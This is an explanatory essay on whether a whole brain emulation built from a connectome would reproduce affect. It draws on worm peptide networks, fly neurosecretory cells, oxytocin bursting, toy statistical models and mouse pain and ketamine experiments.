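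Synapses link about 2.5 per cent of the possible pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Peptides could link 34 per cent if they stay within a nerve bundle, and 44 per cent if they can cross a body region such as the head. No more than 5 per cent of the peptide links coincide with a synapse. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had already reported that monoamines and peptides act mostly outside the synaptic connectome.

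The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, yet the worm dies without them. In the peptide map, they have strong links in both directions with the rest of the nervous system. Six neurons have more peptide links than any of the 11 best-connected cells in the synaptic connectome. Earlier work had tied three of the six, the two AVK cells and PVT, to sleep and arousal.

These links are inferred from gene expression, so they show where a signal could pass rather than where one does. The count could also be too low, because the worm has about 150 genes for known or predicted peptide receptors and only 51 of them had a known partner at the chosen threshold.

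Randi and colleagues measured signals directly by using light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recording calcium, a marker of neural activity, across the rest of the head. Their data cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all pairs in the head, and 1,310 of these passed a strict test for a reliable response. They then built a model from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory, and activated the same neurons in the model.

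The model was right that neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more. But across all pairs the fit was very poor. The R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than assigning every pair the same average response. Letting a computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing synapse improved the fit, but it was still poor.

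To find out how much of the mismatch came from signals outside synapses, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release dense-core vesicles properly and so lack most peptide and monoamine signalling. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the connectome predicted responses better in the mutants than in normal worms, though still badly. So modulators account for part of the error, and wrong guesses about ordinary synapses probably account for much of the rest.

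The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few, weak outgoing synapses. The model predicted that activating RID would not affect three types of sensory neuron, but all three responded strongly in normal worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or vanished. The screen found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through peptides, many of them within seconds. Peptides can therefore carry some of the signals that modellers usually attribute to synapses, as well as slowly adjusting synaptic signalling.

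Randi and colleagues studied worms about a millimetre long, and they caution that in a larger brain diffusion might limit the speed, strength or reach of peptide signals. Their worms were also immobilised and belonged to a sluggish strain. Even so, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex express several neuropeptides and several peptide receptors, so mammals have the machinery for peptide signalling too.

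Models that use activity data as well as wiring can do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons that help control forward and backward crawling, and its simulation yields a propagation map of the same kind as Randi and colleagues measured. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the relationship between the worm's wiring and function as unresolved, but finds wiring a robust guide in some cases, particularly in locomotion circuits. If wiring predicts crawling better than it predicts arousal, a team that checks its digital worm by watching it crawl is testing the part most likely to be right, and a good result may not transfer to arousal.

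### Hormone cells in the fly

Wiring can still reveal a lot about a hormonal system. In *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, McKim, Gera and colleagues (2026) identified 80 hormone-releasing cells in the fly's brain, including six that make a relative of the mammalian stress hormone CRH. Together, the 80 cells do roughly what the hypothalamus does in a mammal.

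The connectome clearly showed which inputs drive the hormone cells. Sensory signals from the gut influenced them more strongly than signals from any other sense. Neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body also contact them, which suggests that a fly coordinates its hormones with its movements. In fly larvae, *Unveiling the sensory and interneuronal pathways of the neuroendocrine connectome in Drosophila* used a network model to predict a circuit through which carbon dioxide acts on hormone cells.

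The connectome provided little information about the cells' outputs. The cells make few synapses because they release their products into the blood, so McKim and colleagues needed gene-expression data to work out which tissues have receptors for which hormone. They also needed genetic labels and antibody staining to identify some of the cells, and 24 of the 80 still had no known hormone or transmitter.

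Electron microscopy unexpectedly helped distinguish two groups of six cells that looked alike and sat close together. The team compared the shade of grey of their dense-core vesicles with that of vesicles in a neuron known to contain one of the two candidate peptides. In two of three connectomes, the shade matched for one group but not the other. The result is modest, but it means that the images contain more chemical information than the wiring diagram extracted from them.

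A fly model built from this connectome could send the right signals to the right hormone cells at the right time, but those signals would have no effect unless the modeller had added the blood, the receptors and their effects from other data.

### More kinds of cell in the deep brain

A modeller could fill in those missing facts by identifying each neuron's type from the scan and looking up the receptors and peptides that type usually has. *Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), describes how well typing works in the fly's visual system, where circuits repeat in columns, so about 10,000 neurons fall into a few hundred types.

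Deep brain regions get less attention than the cortex and are harder to study. Atlases of the mouse and human brains published in late 2023, which sort cells by the genes they use, list more types of neuron in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex. Cortical types recur across a wide sheet that electrodes and microscopes can reach. A type in the hypothalamus or brainstem may have only a few thousand cells, mixed in with many other types and, in a human, several centimetres deep.

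In these systems, shape and position are less likely to be enough to identify a cell, so the scan needs chemical labels. Models also need more sets of parameters, with fewer recordings to fit each one. An engineer with a fixed budget would get better results per hour of work in the cortex, and that choice would improve scores on tests of memory and perception.

Looking up a neuron's receptors by its type also assumes that the type determines them. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compares related worm species that share the same neuron types. The species differ in which neurons express which peptides, and even more in which neurons express which peptide receptors. Two people are far more alike than two species, so average human values may work quite well. But an emulation of a particular person would then have the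 typical person's receptors, and differences in mood between people may depend partly on differences in those receptors.

### Milk release, step by step

The best-understood example of modulators acting without synapses comes from nursing mothers. Oxytocin neurons in the supraoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, send their axons to the pituitary gland. While the young suckle, these neurons all fire a short burst together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast let down milk.

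The oxytocin cells are not linked to one another by synapses or electrical junctions, although at first an elaborate circuit seemed to be turning irregular sucking into regular, synchronised bursts. Experimenters found that oxytocin released inside the nucleus helps to organise the bursts, but they did not know where it came from or what triggered its release. Gareth Leng, a physiologist who spent much of his career on the problem, writes that the explanation took another twenty years. His group's 2008 computer model reproduced the bursts from the properties of the cells, roughly as follows.

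1. Suckling raises the input to the oxytocin cells a little and, over minutes, prepares vesicles in their dendrites for release.
2. When some cells happen to fire more than usual, their dendrites release oxytocin. It diffuses to metabotropic receptors on the same cells and their neighbours and excites them.
3. The neighbours release oxytocin in turn. Excitation builds on itself until the whole population bursts, and the axons carry the burst to the pituitary.
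4. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, which weaken the excitatory input to the cells. The supply of prepared vesicles runs down as well. The cells quieten, and the next burst has to wait until the supply recovers.

If someone emulated a nursing mother's brain from a perfect connectome and nothing else, the oxytocin cells would be in the right places with the right inputs. But when a simulated baby suckled, each cell would fire a little faster, independently of the others, and the cells would not release a pulse of oxytocin. The emulated mother would still recognise the baby, remember its name and hold it correctly, and no test of memory or perception in Linssen and Koene's battery would detect the missing pulse.

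Byrnes concludes that such a mechanism is hard to get right without knowing what it is for. Someone who knows that these cells produce a pulse every few minutes during suckling can write that rule in an afternoon. Deriving the pulse from the properties of the cells took decades, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what they were trying to explain. A team that emulates a whole brain from the bottom up often won't know what a given nucleus should do, so it can't tell when the model has got it wrong. Byrnes favours mapping a human connectome, but he thinks people must also work out how the brain functions before uploads will work.

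An engineer could leave out the oxytocin cells and have the software add a pulse of oxytocin to the simulated blood every few minutes, and the milk would still flow. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this would be a simulation of the nucleus, not an emulation. Oxytocin released from the cells' dendrites may also spread to other parts of the brain and contribute to the mother's attachment and calm, and a rule written only to trigger milk release would not reproduce those effects.

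Byrnes quotes an opposing view from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *Age of Em* that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in the cell. Engineers have built artificial ears and eyes on this basis, and Hanson expects them to build whole brains the same way once researchers understand how each kind of cell handles its signals.

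Hanson's examples are both sense organs, where trains of spikes carry nearly all the information, so they are the most favourable cases for his argument. The oxytocin example doesn't strictly conflict with that argument. Dendritic oxytocin is a signal that the cells evolved to send, and the 2008 model captured it with only a handful of variables and without simulating individual molecules. Hanson could say that engineers need to include more signal variables than spikes and synapses, but only a finite number of them. The example does show that the connectome alone is not enough.

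### What the roadmap assumes about chemistry and the body

Sandberg and Bostrom call modulatory interactions "probably crucial" and want a quantitative model of each one in addition to the wiring diagram. They describe producing these models as a sizeable challenge for neuroscience. In 2003 the human genome had some 150 to 200 "orphan" receptors, whose matching chemicals were unknown. Researchers were then matching seven or eight receptors a year, and at that rate Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to take about twenty more years and reveal around 50 new transmitters.

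Their summary table presents unknown modulators as less of a problem than their text does. It rates them as very likely to matter but only a minor problem to implement, because they should resemble the known ones. That is fair for the software, where one more modulator means a few more variables per cell. The hard part is measuring how each cell responds to it, and that work has gone slowly in the worm.

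They treat body chemistry, part of which the model must include, similarly. They estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, most of which take seconds or longer to change, so the computation would be small compared with the brain's. This estimate works better for chemicals such as glucose and salts than for affect. A modeller who knows how much cortisol is in the blood still doesn't know what it does to a neuron in the amygdala over the following week.

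The roadmap also assumes "brain-centredness", meaning that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. This may well hold for behaviour, which is the roadmap's stated goal, but it's less safe for pain. Circuits in the spinal cord amplify or damp pain signals before they reach the brain, and after an injury they can stay sensitised for months. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a generic spinal cord might do, since it could adapt to the emulated brain. A person with long-standing back pain might then lose part of it in the upload, and someone else could gain pain she never had. But they note that including the cord would add very little to the scan, since it weighs about 2.5 per cent as much as the brain. The gut raises a similar worry if the mammalian hypothalamus responds to it as closely as the fly's hormone cells do.

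Scanning also loses the modulators that were diffusing through the brain at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and expect it mainly to cause some amnesia for the period just before the scan. They point out that people recover with their identity intact from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water that had stopped their brain activity. But those people still had their own receptors and glands, which could restore the right levels. In an emulation, engineers would choose the starting concentrations, and the modelled receptors and feedback loops would determine the mood that followed.

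### Can molecular labelling fill the gap?

The strongest reply is that these limits apply to one kind of microscope. Expansion microscopy soaks preserved tissue in a polymer and swells it to up to twenty times its size, so that a light microscope can resolve details that used to require an electron microscope. Light microscopy can also show coloured antibodies that researchers attach to chosen proteins, so in principle the same scan could show both the wiring and the receptors.

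In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes two further advances. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives neurons combinations of proteins that act as barcodes, so each cell lights up in its own colour and is easier to trace. Google's PATHFINDER software proofreads the tracing automatically. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough.

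So far these gains are mainly in wiring. The barcodes show which cell a branch belongs to, but detecting receptors requires separate antibodies. The human genome encodes about 800 receptors of the main metabotropic family. About half of them serve the senses, which leaves some 400 to label. Labelling would help much more with some of the missing information than with the rest.

| Missing from the wiring diagram | What labelling could add |
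|---|---|
| Receptor types | Most of it, given a reliable antibody for each type |
| Release outside synapses | Which peptides a cell stores and where, but not when it releases them |
| Diffusion | Little, although the scan itself supplies the shape of the gaps between cells |
| Metabotropic cascades | Which proteins carried phosphate groups at death, but not the speed or strength of the cascade |
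| Gene expression | A snapshot of the chosen genes or proteins |
| Hormones in the blood | Their receptors in the brain, but not their levels over a day or a month |

Even a complete set of labels would show only how much of each labeled molecule is present. To build a model, someone would still have to measure the molecules' effects in living cells, for example how a given number of serotonin receptors affects each type of neuron. The barcodes are also harder to use in people because neurons have to make the proteins themselves, so the genes would have to be delivered into the person's brain before death.

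In his October 2025 guide to brain emulation, Schons reported that no molecularly annotated connectome existed yet for any species, though he thought expansion microscopy could produce one soon. In September 2026, Kyllmann and Keesey still described combining wiring with modulatory signalling and gene expression as future work. The first such connectome will probably be of a fly or a small piece of mouse brain. If that piece is cortex, like the largest mouse samples so far, it will leave out the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

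## Whether accuracy in one part of a brain model carries over to the rest

An engineer could accept all of these gaps and still expect a model that performs well in the cortex to be roughly right in the hypothalamus. The engineer might reason that the same scan and method produced both regions, or that a serious fault in the hypothalamus would disrupt the cortex.

### One scan and one method

A team would most likely preserve the brain once, image it in one long run, trace the cells with one program and use one set of rules to turn them into equations. If the emulation then passes a broad set of memory and perception tests, the team learns that preservation didn't wreck the tissue, the program didn't lose too many fibres, and the rules give sensible connection strengths. A failure at any of these steps would have made the model of the brainstem inaccurate too. Early emulations will probably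 fail in these basic ways more often than in subtle ones, so a pass should remove a good deal of doubt about every region.

The fly brain model lends some support to the idea that accuracy in one part of a brain model carries over to the rest. Shiu and colleagues applied one rule with one free parameter to every neuron, and the model made good predictions about both taste and touch.

Zanichelli and colleagues rely on the same idea in their strategy for large brains. Because nobody can record from every neuron in a mammal, they want researchers to learn how structure predicts function in worms, flies and young zebrafish, and apply what they learn to scans of mammalian brains. They cite one such rule that already works in a mammal. Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in the mouse's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and found that a synapse's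 size reliably predicts its strength.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the steps common to all regions work, and that if they do, there is a 30 per cent chance that the extra steps for modulators and hormones also work. Before any test, the chance that the affective circuits are accurate is 15 per cent. A convincing pass on tests that depend only on the common steps raises it to 30 per cent. More tests of the same sort can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the extra steps.

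### Hanson's case for copying signals

Robin Hanson's view that the signals in a brain are largely isolated from its other physics gives a more general reason to expect one method to work everywhere. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that this isolation exists in any signal processor, meaning any device that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Such a device has vastly more physical detail than signals, and it couldn't do its job if that detail often interfered with them. An emulator therefore needs only the main signals in each part of the brain and how that part turns inputs into outputs. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that it's enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels of organisation.

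The writer Tim Lee objected that computers are easy to emulate only because their designers wrote down which details matter. Brains come with no such specification, so a modeller has to guess, and small errors would grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson replied that the weather is a bad comparison because nothing selected it to process signals. The physicist Richard Jones raised a related objection, that brains have no clean layer of digital signals and that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that one could say the same of bones or lungs, yet engineers have made working replacements for many organs. He adds that most people who think emulation is possible expect the scan to need substantial chemical as well as spatial detail, so he isn't claiming that a connectome would be enough.

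If Hanson is right, the argument covers serotonin cells as well as cortical ones, because serotonin release is a signal that evolution shaped. A 2012 Econlib post calls his theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies", but that objection is about what a mind is and doesn't affect whether the copied circuits would do what the original ones did.

Modellers still need to know which signals to copy. In a 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", described drawing a box around a piece of brain and working out how it turns inputs into outputs, which requires first deciding which inputs and outputs count. For a piece of a computer chip, the ones and zeros count and the heat doesn't. Koene guessed that the timing and patterns of spikes would often be enough, but that modellers would need more detail in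 some places, for example to distinguish types of receptor.

A list containing only spikes would probably capture most of what matters in many cortical cells, but it would leave out the signal that synchronises the oxytocin cells.

Hanson's evidence that brains are robust also weakens the inference from accurate cognition to accurate affect. He points out that the brain still works reasonably well when flooded with chemicals made to interfere with neurotransmitters, and that people on moderate doses of drugs can do most of what most jobs require. He is mainly claiming that emulations could replace workers across most of the economy, and for that purpose the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs is "plenty sufficient". But if a person with altered neurotransmitter signalling can do her job, an emulation with a similar alteration could do it too, and its employer would have no reason to suspect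 that anything was wrong with its mood.

### Gaps in the method's inputs

A method that works well in one brain region gives poor results in another if its inputs are worse there. For modulatory cells, the scan usually doesn't show the receptors or the chemical signalling they trigger. The rule that estimates a synapse's strength from its size can't be applied where a serotonin fibre releases its transmitter with no receiving cell opposite.

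Modellers also have less data to check affective circuits against. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings from mice concentrate on the cortex and a few other areas, and sensors can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators in a living brain. If a rule gives the wrong firing rates in visual cortex, someone will compare them with recordings and correct the rule, but the same mistake in the raphe nuclei could go uncorrected.

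A method can also carry over poorly from one sensory circuit to another. The fly models failed on Usnea and the reward neurons, but Minnick and colleagues also had to adjust the smell system by hand.

Tuning weakens the inference from accuracy in one part of an emulation to accuracy in the rest. An emulation will score poorly when it first runs, and engineers will adjust its settings until the scores improve. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that fitting by trial and error can hide the fact that different settings give similar outputs, without showing which settings are biologically correct. Settings that strongly affect the scores will end up close to their true values, or at least in a combination that works, but settings that barely affect the scores can stay at their initial values.

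A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposes an extreme form of tuning. He would record a real mouse with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to control a digital mouse until it behaved the same way, with "no neuroscience required, strictly speaking". If the recordings included limping, the digital mouse might limp convincingly after an injury. But many different internal processes could produce that limp, and the training wouldn't favour the one real mice use.

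### How far an error in affect disturbs the rest

According to the argument from coupling, such an error couldn't stay hidden because everything in the brain is connected. Some modelling evidence suggests that activity spreads widely. *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections* trained a simulated network on recordings from mice that had learned to lick left or right. Training adjusted only some of the network's excitatory neurons, but task-related activity spread to the untrained neurons through the network's other connections. Errors presumably spread similarly. But this was a model of a single area of cortex, and how much an error in the brainstem would affect a task in the cortex depends on how strongly the two regions are coupled.

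A toy model makes the dependence explicit. All its numbers are invented. Let s be the aversive input, for example from a burn, and let the affective state be

a = k·s,

where k is how strongly the brain responds to that input. Let the state that a task measures be

y = u + e·a,

where u is the contribution of the task itself and e is the coupling, or how much affect alters performance.

Suppose that k is 1 in the original brain and 3 in the emulation, so that the same burn produces three times as much pain. If e is 0.02 and s is 1, affect adds 0.02 to the original's task state and 0.06 to the emulation's. The difference is 0.04. If performance varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians would call small. The usual formula gives the number of trials needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per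 cent significance level:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 per system.

That is feasible, but both the emulation and the original person would have to do all 390 trials while being burned. On an ordinary memory test s is 0, so the difference is also 0, and no number of trials would reveal it. If the test is mildly frustrating and s is 0.1, each system would need about 39,000 trials.

An emulation with no affect (k = 0) would be harder to detect than one with triple the pain. Its task state would differ from the original's by only 0.02, and detecting that difference would take about 1,570 trials per system, even if s = 1.

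These figures depend heavily on the coupling, e. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.02, four trials per system would be enough to detect the tripled pain, and e may be nearer 0.2 for tasks that rely heavily on neuromodulators. The toy model also leaves out feedback, which is common in real affective circuits. If a fault made a feedback loop unstable, the emulation might panic without end or fall into something like a coma, and its testers would notice. Passing ordinary tests therefore rules out the most extreme errors, but it is much weaker evidence against a stable error, such as pain that is three times too strong.

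Even tests done in pain might not show whether an emulation's pain circuits are accurate. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = u + e·k·s, so performance depends only on the product of e and k. An emulation with k at 3 and e at about 0.0067 would match the original on every task at every value of s, however many trials were run. It would feel, or at least register, three times as much pain as the original, but each unit of pain would disturb its work a third as much. Engineers who tuned an emulation to match the original's performance in pain could easily produce this error.

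### What wiring and recordings can settle

A modeller needs evidence from inside the system to separate e from k. The wiring helps determine e because it shows which affective cells connect to the circuits behind the task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes earlier theory that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the right one.

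Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the teacher, stood in for a real brain with a mapped connectome. The other, the student, had the same wiring but not the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the circuit that drives a larva's movements and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is heading.

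The student network predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had the connectome and recordings from a small number of neurons, but it failed without the connectome. The number of neurons researchers need to record depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, roughly how many independent patterns it contains, not on the network's size. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

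This is the most encouraging result for transfer so far, but it supports a different inference from the one at issue. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks matched activity recorded inside the teacher network, which contains far more information than a task score. In the toy model, the equivalent would be recording a few of the cells that carry a while s is above zero, and working out k from those recordings. If an affective system has only a few independent patterns of activity, recordings from a few well-placed electrodes might constrain much of a model of it.

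The student also had the teacher's true wiring, and the only unknowns were the properties of single neurons. Nobody has shown that the result holds in a real hypothalamus, where neurons also communicate through chemicals that no wiring diagram shows. To emulate a person, engineers would need recordings made deep in her brain while she was alive. Without them, they would have to use measurements from other people or animals.

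Training a brain model on a task can help it predict neural activity when all the neurons being predicted help with the task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with neural recordings from living flies, which the training had not used. They also showed that this approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains.

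Here, task performance did carry over to internal accuracy, and this is the strongest evidence for the second premise of the transfer argument, that broad success requires the right internal dynamics. It doesn't support the third premise, because motion detection doesn't depend on a fly's dopamine or hunger the way it depends on those visual neurons. Even within the visual system, wiring and training didn't fully determine the models' responses, and for some analyses Lappalainen and colleagues selected the trained models whose responses matched recorded data.

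A model that fits ordinary data better than another can still be worse at predicting what happens when something disturbs the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared a standard neural network with one built under biological constraints, after fitting both to recordings from the cortex. The standard network did better on new ordinary trials, but the biologically constrained one did better on trials where the experimenters had used light to disturb the activity of some neurons. Injuries, drugs and bereavements also push a brain out of its ordinary range, and errors in affect would matter most then.

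### What a pass is worth

An observer who has only task scores can still work out how much to learn from them. Call an emulation faithful if its affective circuits are accurate and unfaithful if they aren't. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says that

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an emulation passes tests of cognition and perception if its affective circuits are accurate, divided by the probability that it passes if they are inaccurate. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is 1.125, and a pass raises an observer's credence that the affective circuits are accurate from 0.50 to 0.53. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio is 4.5, and a pass raises her credence from 0.50 to 0.82.

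In the toy model, the faithful and unfaithful emulations produce nearly the same scores when e·s is close to zero, so the ratio of their pass rates is close to 1. The ratio grows when a test provokes strong affect or when affect strongly alters performance.

Passing ten tests of memory and perception gives little more evidence that an emulation is faithful than passing one. If the tests were independent, ten passes at a ratio of 1.125 each would multiply to about 3.2 and raise the observer's probability from 0.50 to 0.76. Independence requires that, among unfaithful emulations, passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely. But an unfaithful emulation that passes the first test usually does so because its fault doesn't affect memory or perception, so it will pass the other nine too.

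Suppose that 80 per cent of unfaithful emulations have faults that don't affect such tests, so they pass each test 90 per cent of the time, as faithful ones do. The other 20 per cent have faults that do affect the tests, and they pass each one 40 per cent of the time. Overall, unfaithful emulations pass a single test 80 per cent of the time, as before.

After ten passes, almost all the emulations with interfering faults have dropped out. The likelihood ratio is about 1.25, and the observer's credence is 0.56 rather than 0.76. A thousand more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise it any further. In general, if a fraction q of unfaithful emulations do as well on the tests as faithful ones, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/q.

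The case for transfer therefore requires q to be small, which means that few errors in affect leave cognition and perception untouched. Adding a different kind of test also lowers q. If a new test caught half of the faults that the memory and perception tests miss, q would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio could reach 2.5, and the observer's probability could rise to 0.71.

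## Animal experiments that change affect while sensing or learning stays intact

We have no emulations to estimate q from, where q is the share of emulations with unfaithful affective circuits that would pass tests of cognition and perception as faithful ones would. But experimenters can alter affective circuits in living animals, mostly mice, and see what else changes.

Some of these experiments are better guides to q than others. Silencing only the cells that make pain unpleasant was always likely to leave other abilities intact. The success of these experiments shows that such faults are possible, but not how common they would be among engineers' accidental mistakes. Removing a whole chemical system from an animal is closer to what a modeller does by leaving out serotonin, and the results of those experiments are less clear-cut.

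### Pain without the urge to escape

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, looked for such cells in the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps produce fear and other emotions. They watched neurons there through miniature microscopes fixed to the heads of nine mice while pricking a hind paw with a pin or putting hot or cold liquid on it. About 24 per cent of the active neurons belonged to a group that responded to these painful stimuli, and the more strongly the group responded, the more vigorous the mouse's pain behaviour was. About 6 per cent responded to the painful stimuli but not to a bad smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise, a puff of air or an electric shock.

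The team then silenced these neurons. They used mice in which a drug briefly allows only active neurons to acquire a genetic "off switch". They pricked the mice during this period, which put the switch into the cells that respond to pinpricks. A second drug could then turn those cells off.

With the cells off, the mice still pulled the paw away from a pinprick as often as before, and at the same pressure. But they attended to the paw much less afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. Heat gave the same result. Corder and colleagues tested 14 mice in each group. The second drug did not change pain behaviour in mice without the switch.

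Another test used a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six control mice soon learned to stay away from the ends. Seven mice with the cells silenced kept going back and stayed longer on each visit. Silencing made no difference on a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones, which anxious mice avoid. It also didn't affect how well the mice learned to prefer sugar water.

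The results were similar for chronic pain. Six weeks after a nerve injury, mice flinched from a light touch and tried to escape it, and the touch activated many more of the pain cells than it had before the injury. When the team silenced the cells that light touch now activated, the exaggerated flinch remained but most of the escape behaviour disappeared. The team also gave mice a choice between a floor at a neutral temperature and one cooled in steps from 30 to 10 °C. Injured mice normally avoid the cold side even more than healthy ones do, but with the cells silenced they showed almost no preference.

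An emulated mouse with the same fault would pass tests of touch sensitivity and of learning for a sugar reward, but it would fail on the track within an hour. In the toy model of pain and performance, the track reveals the fault because it makes the aversive input s large, whereas a memory test leaves s at zero. None of the tests that Linssen and Koene list for human emulations makes s large.

It is less certain than it seems that sensation stayed intact, however, because a mouse's paw withdrawal is largely a spinal reflex. It shows that the signal reached the spinal cord, but not that the mouse perceived the pinprick as clearly as before. The amygdala's role may not be purely affective either. In *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components*, Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022) attribute the sensory and aversive sides of pain to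 different excitatory inputs to this region.

Errors in the neighbouring central nucleus of the amygdala could also increase pain. According to the review *Pain Perception and Modulation*, this nucleus can increase pain as well as reduce it, partly through the periaqueductal grey.

### A fast blink and a slow squint

Because mice cannot report how a stimulus feels, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, ran the same experiment on mice and people. A short puff of air at the eye made both species blink at once and then keep the eye partly closed for longer. The team suspected that the blink was a reflex and that the slower squint expressed an emotional state.

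They tested this with ketamine, an anaesthetic that at low doses makes people feel detached from their surroundings and blunts their emotions. Four volunteers received salt water on one visit and ketamine on another, in random order, with 40 puffs planned for each session. On salt water they described the puffs as unpleasant. On ketamine they still noticed the puffs and blinked, but they squinted less and the unpleasantness largely went away. The volunteers whose squinting decreased most also reported the biggest change in how the puffs felt.

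That last result matters because it links a behaviour to a report of feeling, which most animal studies can't do. But it comes from only four people, all of whom had taken ketamine before. Although the study was blind, the participants could probably tell the visits apart.

Kauvar and colleagues also gave the puff test to 16 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. They set aside two who had received ketamine as a quick injection. They analyzed brain activity in only seven of the other 14, because they required that ketamine reduce the squint and that the squint recover afterwards. Results from these seven can therefore show what happens in the brain when ketamine suppresses the squint, but not how often ketamine has this effect. Ketamine barely affected some of the excluded patients, perhaps because of their epilepsy drugs, and it weakened the blink itself in at least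 one.

In the seven patients, the puff set off fast activity across much of the brain, followed by a slower, more persistent pattern. Ketamine mainly reduced the persistent part, but it also weakened some fast activity in limbic and attention networks. The brain-wide response did not appear when the team pointed the device away from the patient, so that it made the same noise but no air reached the eye.

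In longer experiments on mice, the squint grew over a run of eight puffs and faded slowly after the last one. The mice also sought rewards less for a while afterwards, so the puffs affected more than the eye. Ketamine and the related drug PCP preserved the blink but stopped the squint from building up. Diazepam, a sedative, and buprenorphine, an opioid, did not have this selective effect. In recordings from thousands of neurons, ketamine did not change how quickly activity rose after a puff, but made it die away sooner. A model in which ketamine changed only the decay time fitted the data well.

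A simplified version of that model shows how such an error could hide. Suppose each puff adds 1 to an emotional state, which then decays with a time constant τ, and that puffs come Δ seconds apart. Just after the nth puff, the state is

z = (1 − e^(−nΔ/τ)) / (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)).

The numbers in this example are invented. Let Δ be 5 seconds. If τ is 20 seconds, z reaches 3.9 after eight puffs. If τ is 2 seconds, as it might be under a drug like ketamine, z reaches only 1.1. If τ is 200 seconds, z reaches 7.3, and a minute later it is still about 28 times as high as in the 20-second case. The first puff raises z by exactly 1 in all three cases, so an emulation with the wrong τ would respond correctly to a single puff at the moment it arrived, but its distress could last far too long.

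The ketamine experiment doesn't show affect changing while cognition stays normal, though, because ketamine also shortened the persistent response to a neutral tone in mice and sped up the decay of spontaneous activity in both species. People probably use similar persistent activity to hold things in mind. Kauvar and colleagues cite work in monkeys in which holding information over a 2.5-second delay depended on NMDA receptors, which ketamine blocks. An emulation in which activity faded too fast everywhere would therefore probably do badly on an N-back test, so a good score would be some evidence that its affective circuits don't have this fault. But a fault confined to the circuits that sustain distress might not affect the score.

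### Holding an aggressive state

In the mouse's ventromedial hypothalamus, a group of cells that carry an oestrogen receptor seems to hold a state for minutes. Stimulating these cells makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. Yet few of them fire specifically during an attack, which puzzled researchers who studied the cells individually.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, analysed the combined activity of hypothalamic cells in six male mice that met intruders in their cages. About a fifth of the cells contributed to one pattern, which grew stronger as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, its strength averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted him to assert dominance and 0.82 while it attacked. The pattern stayed strong between attacks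 and took tens of seconds to fade after the intruder left.

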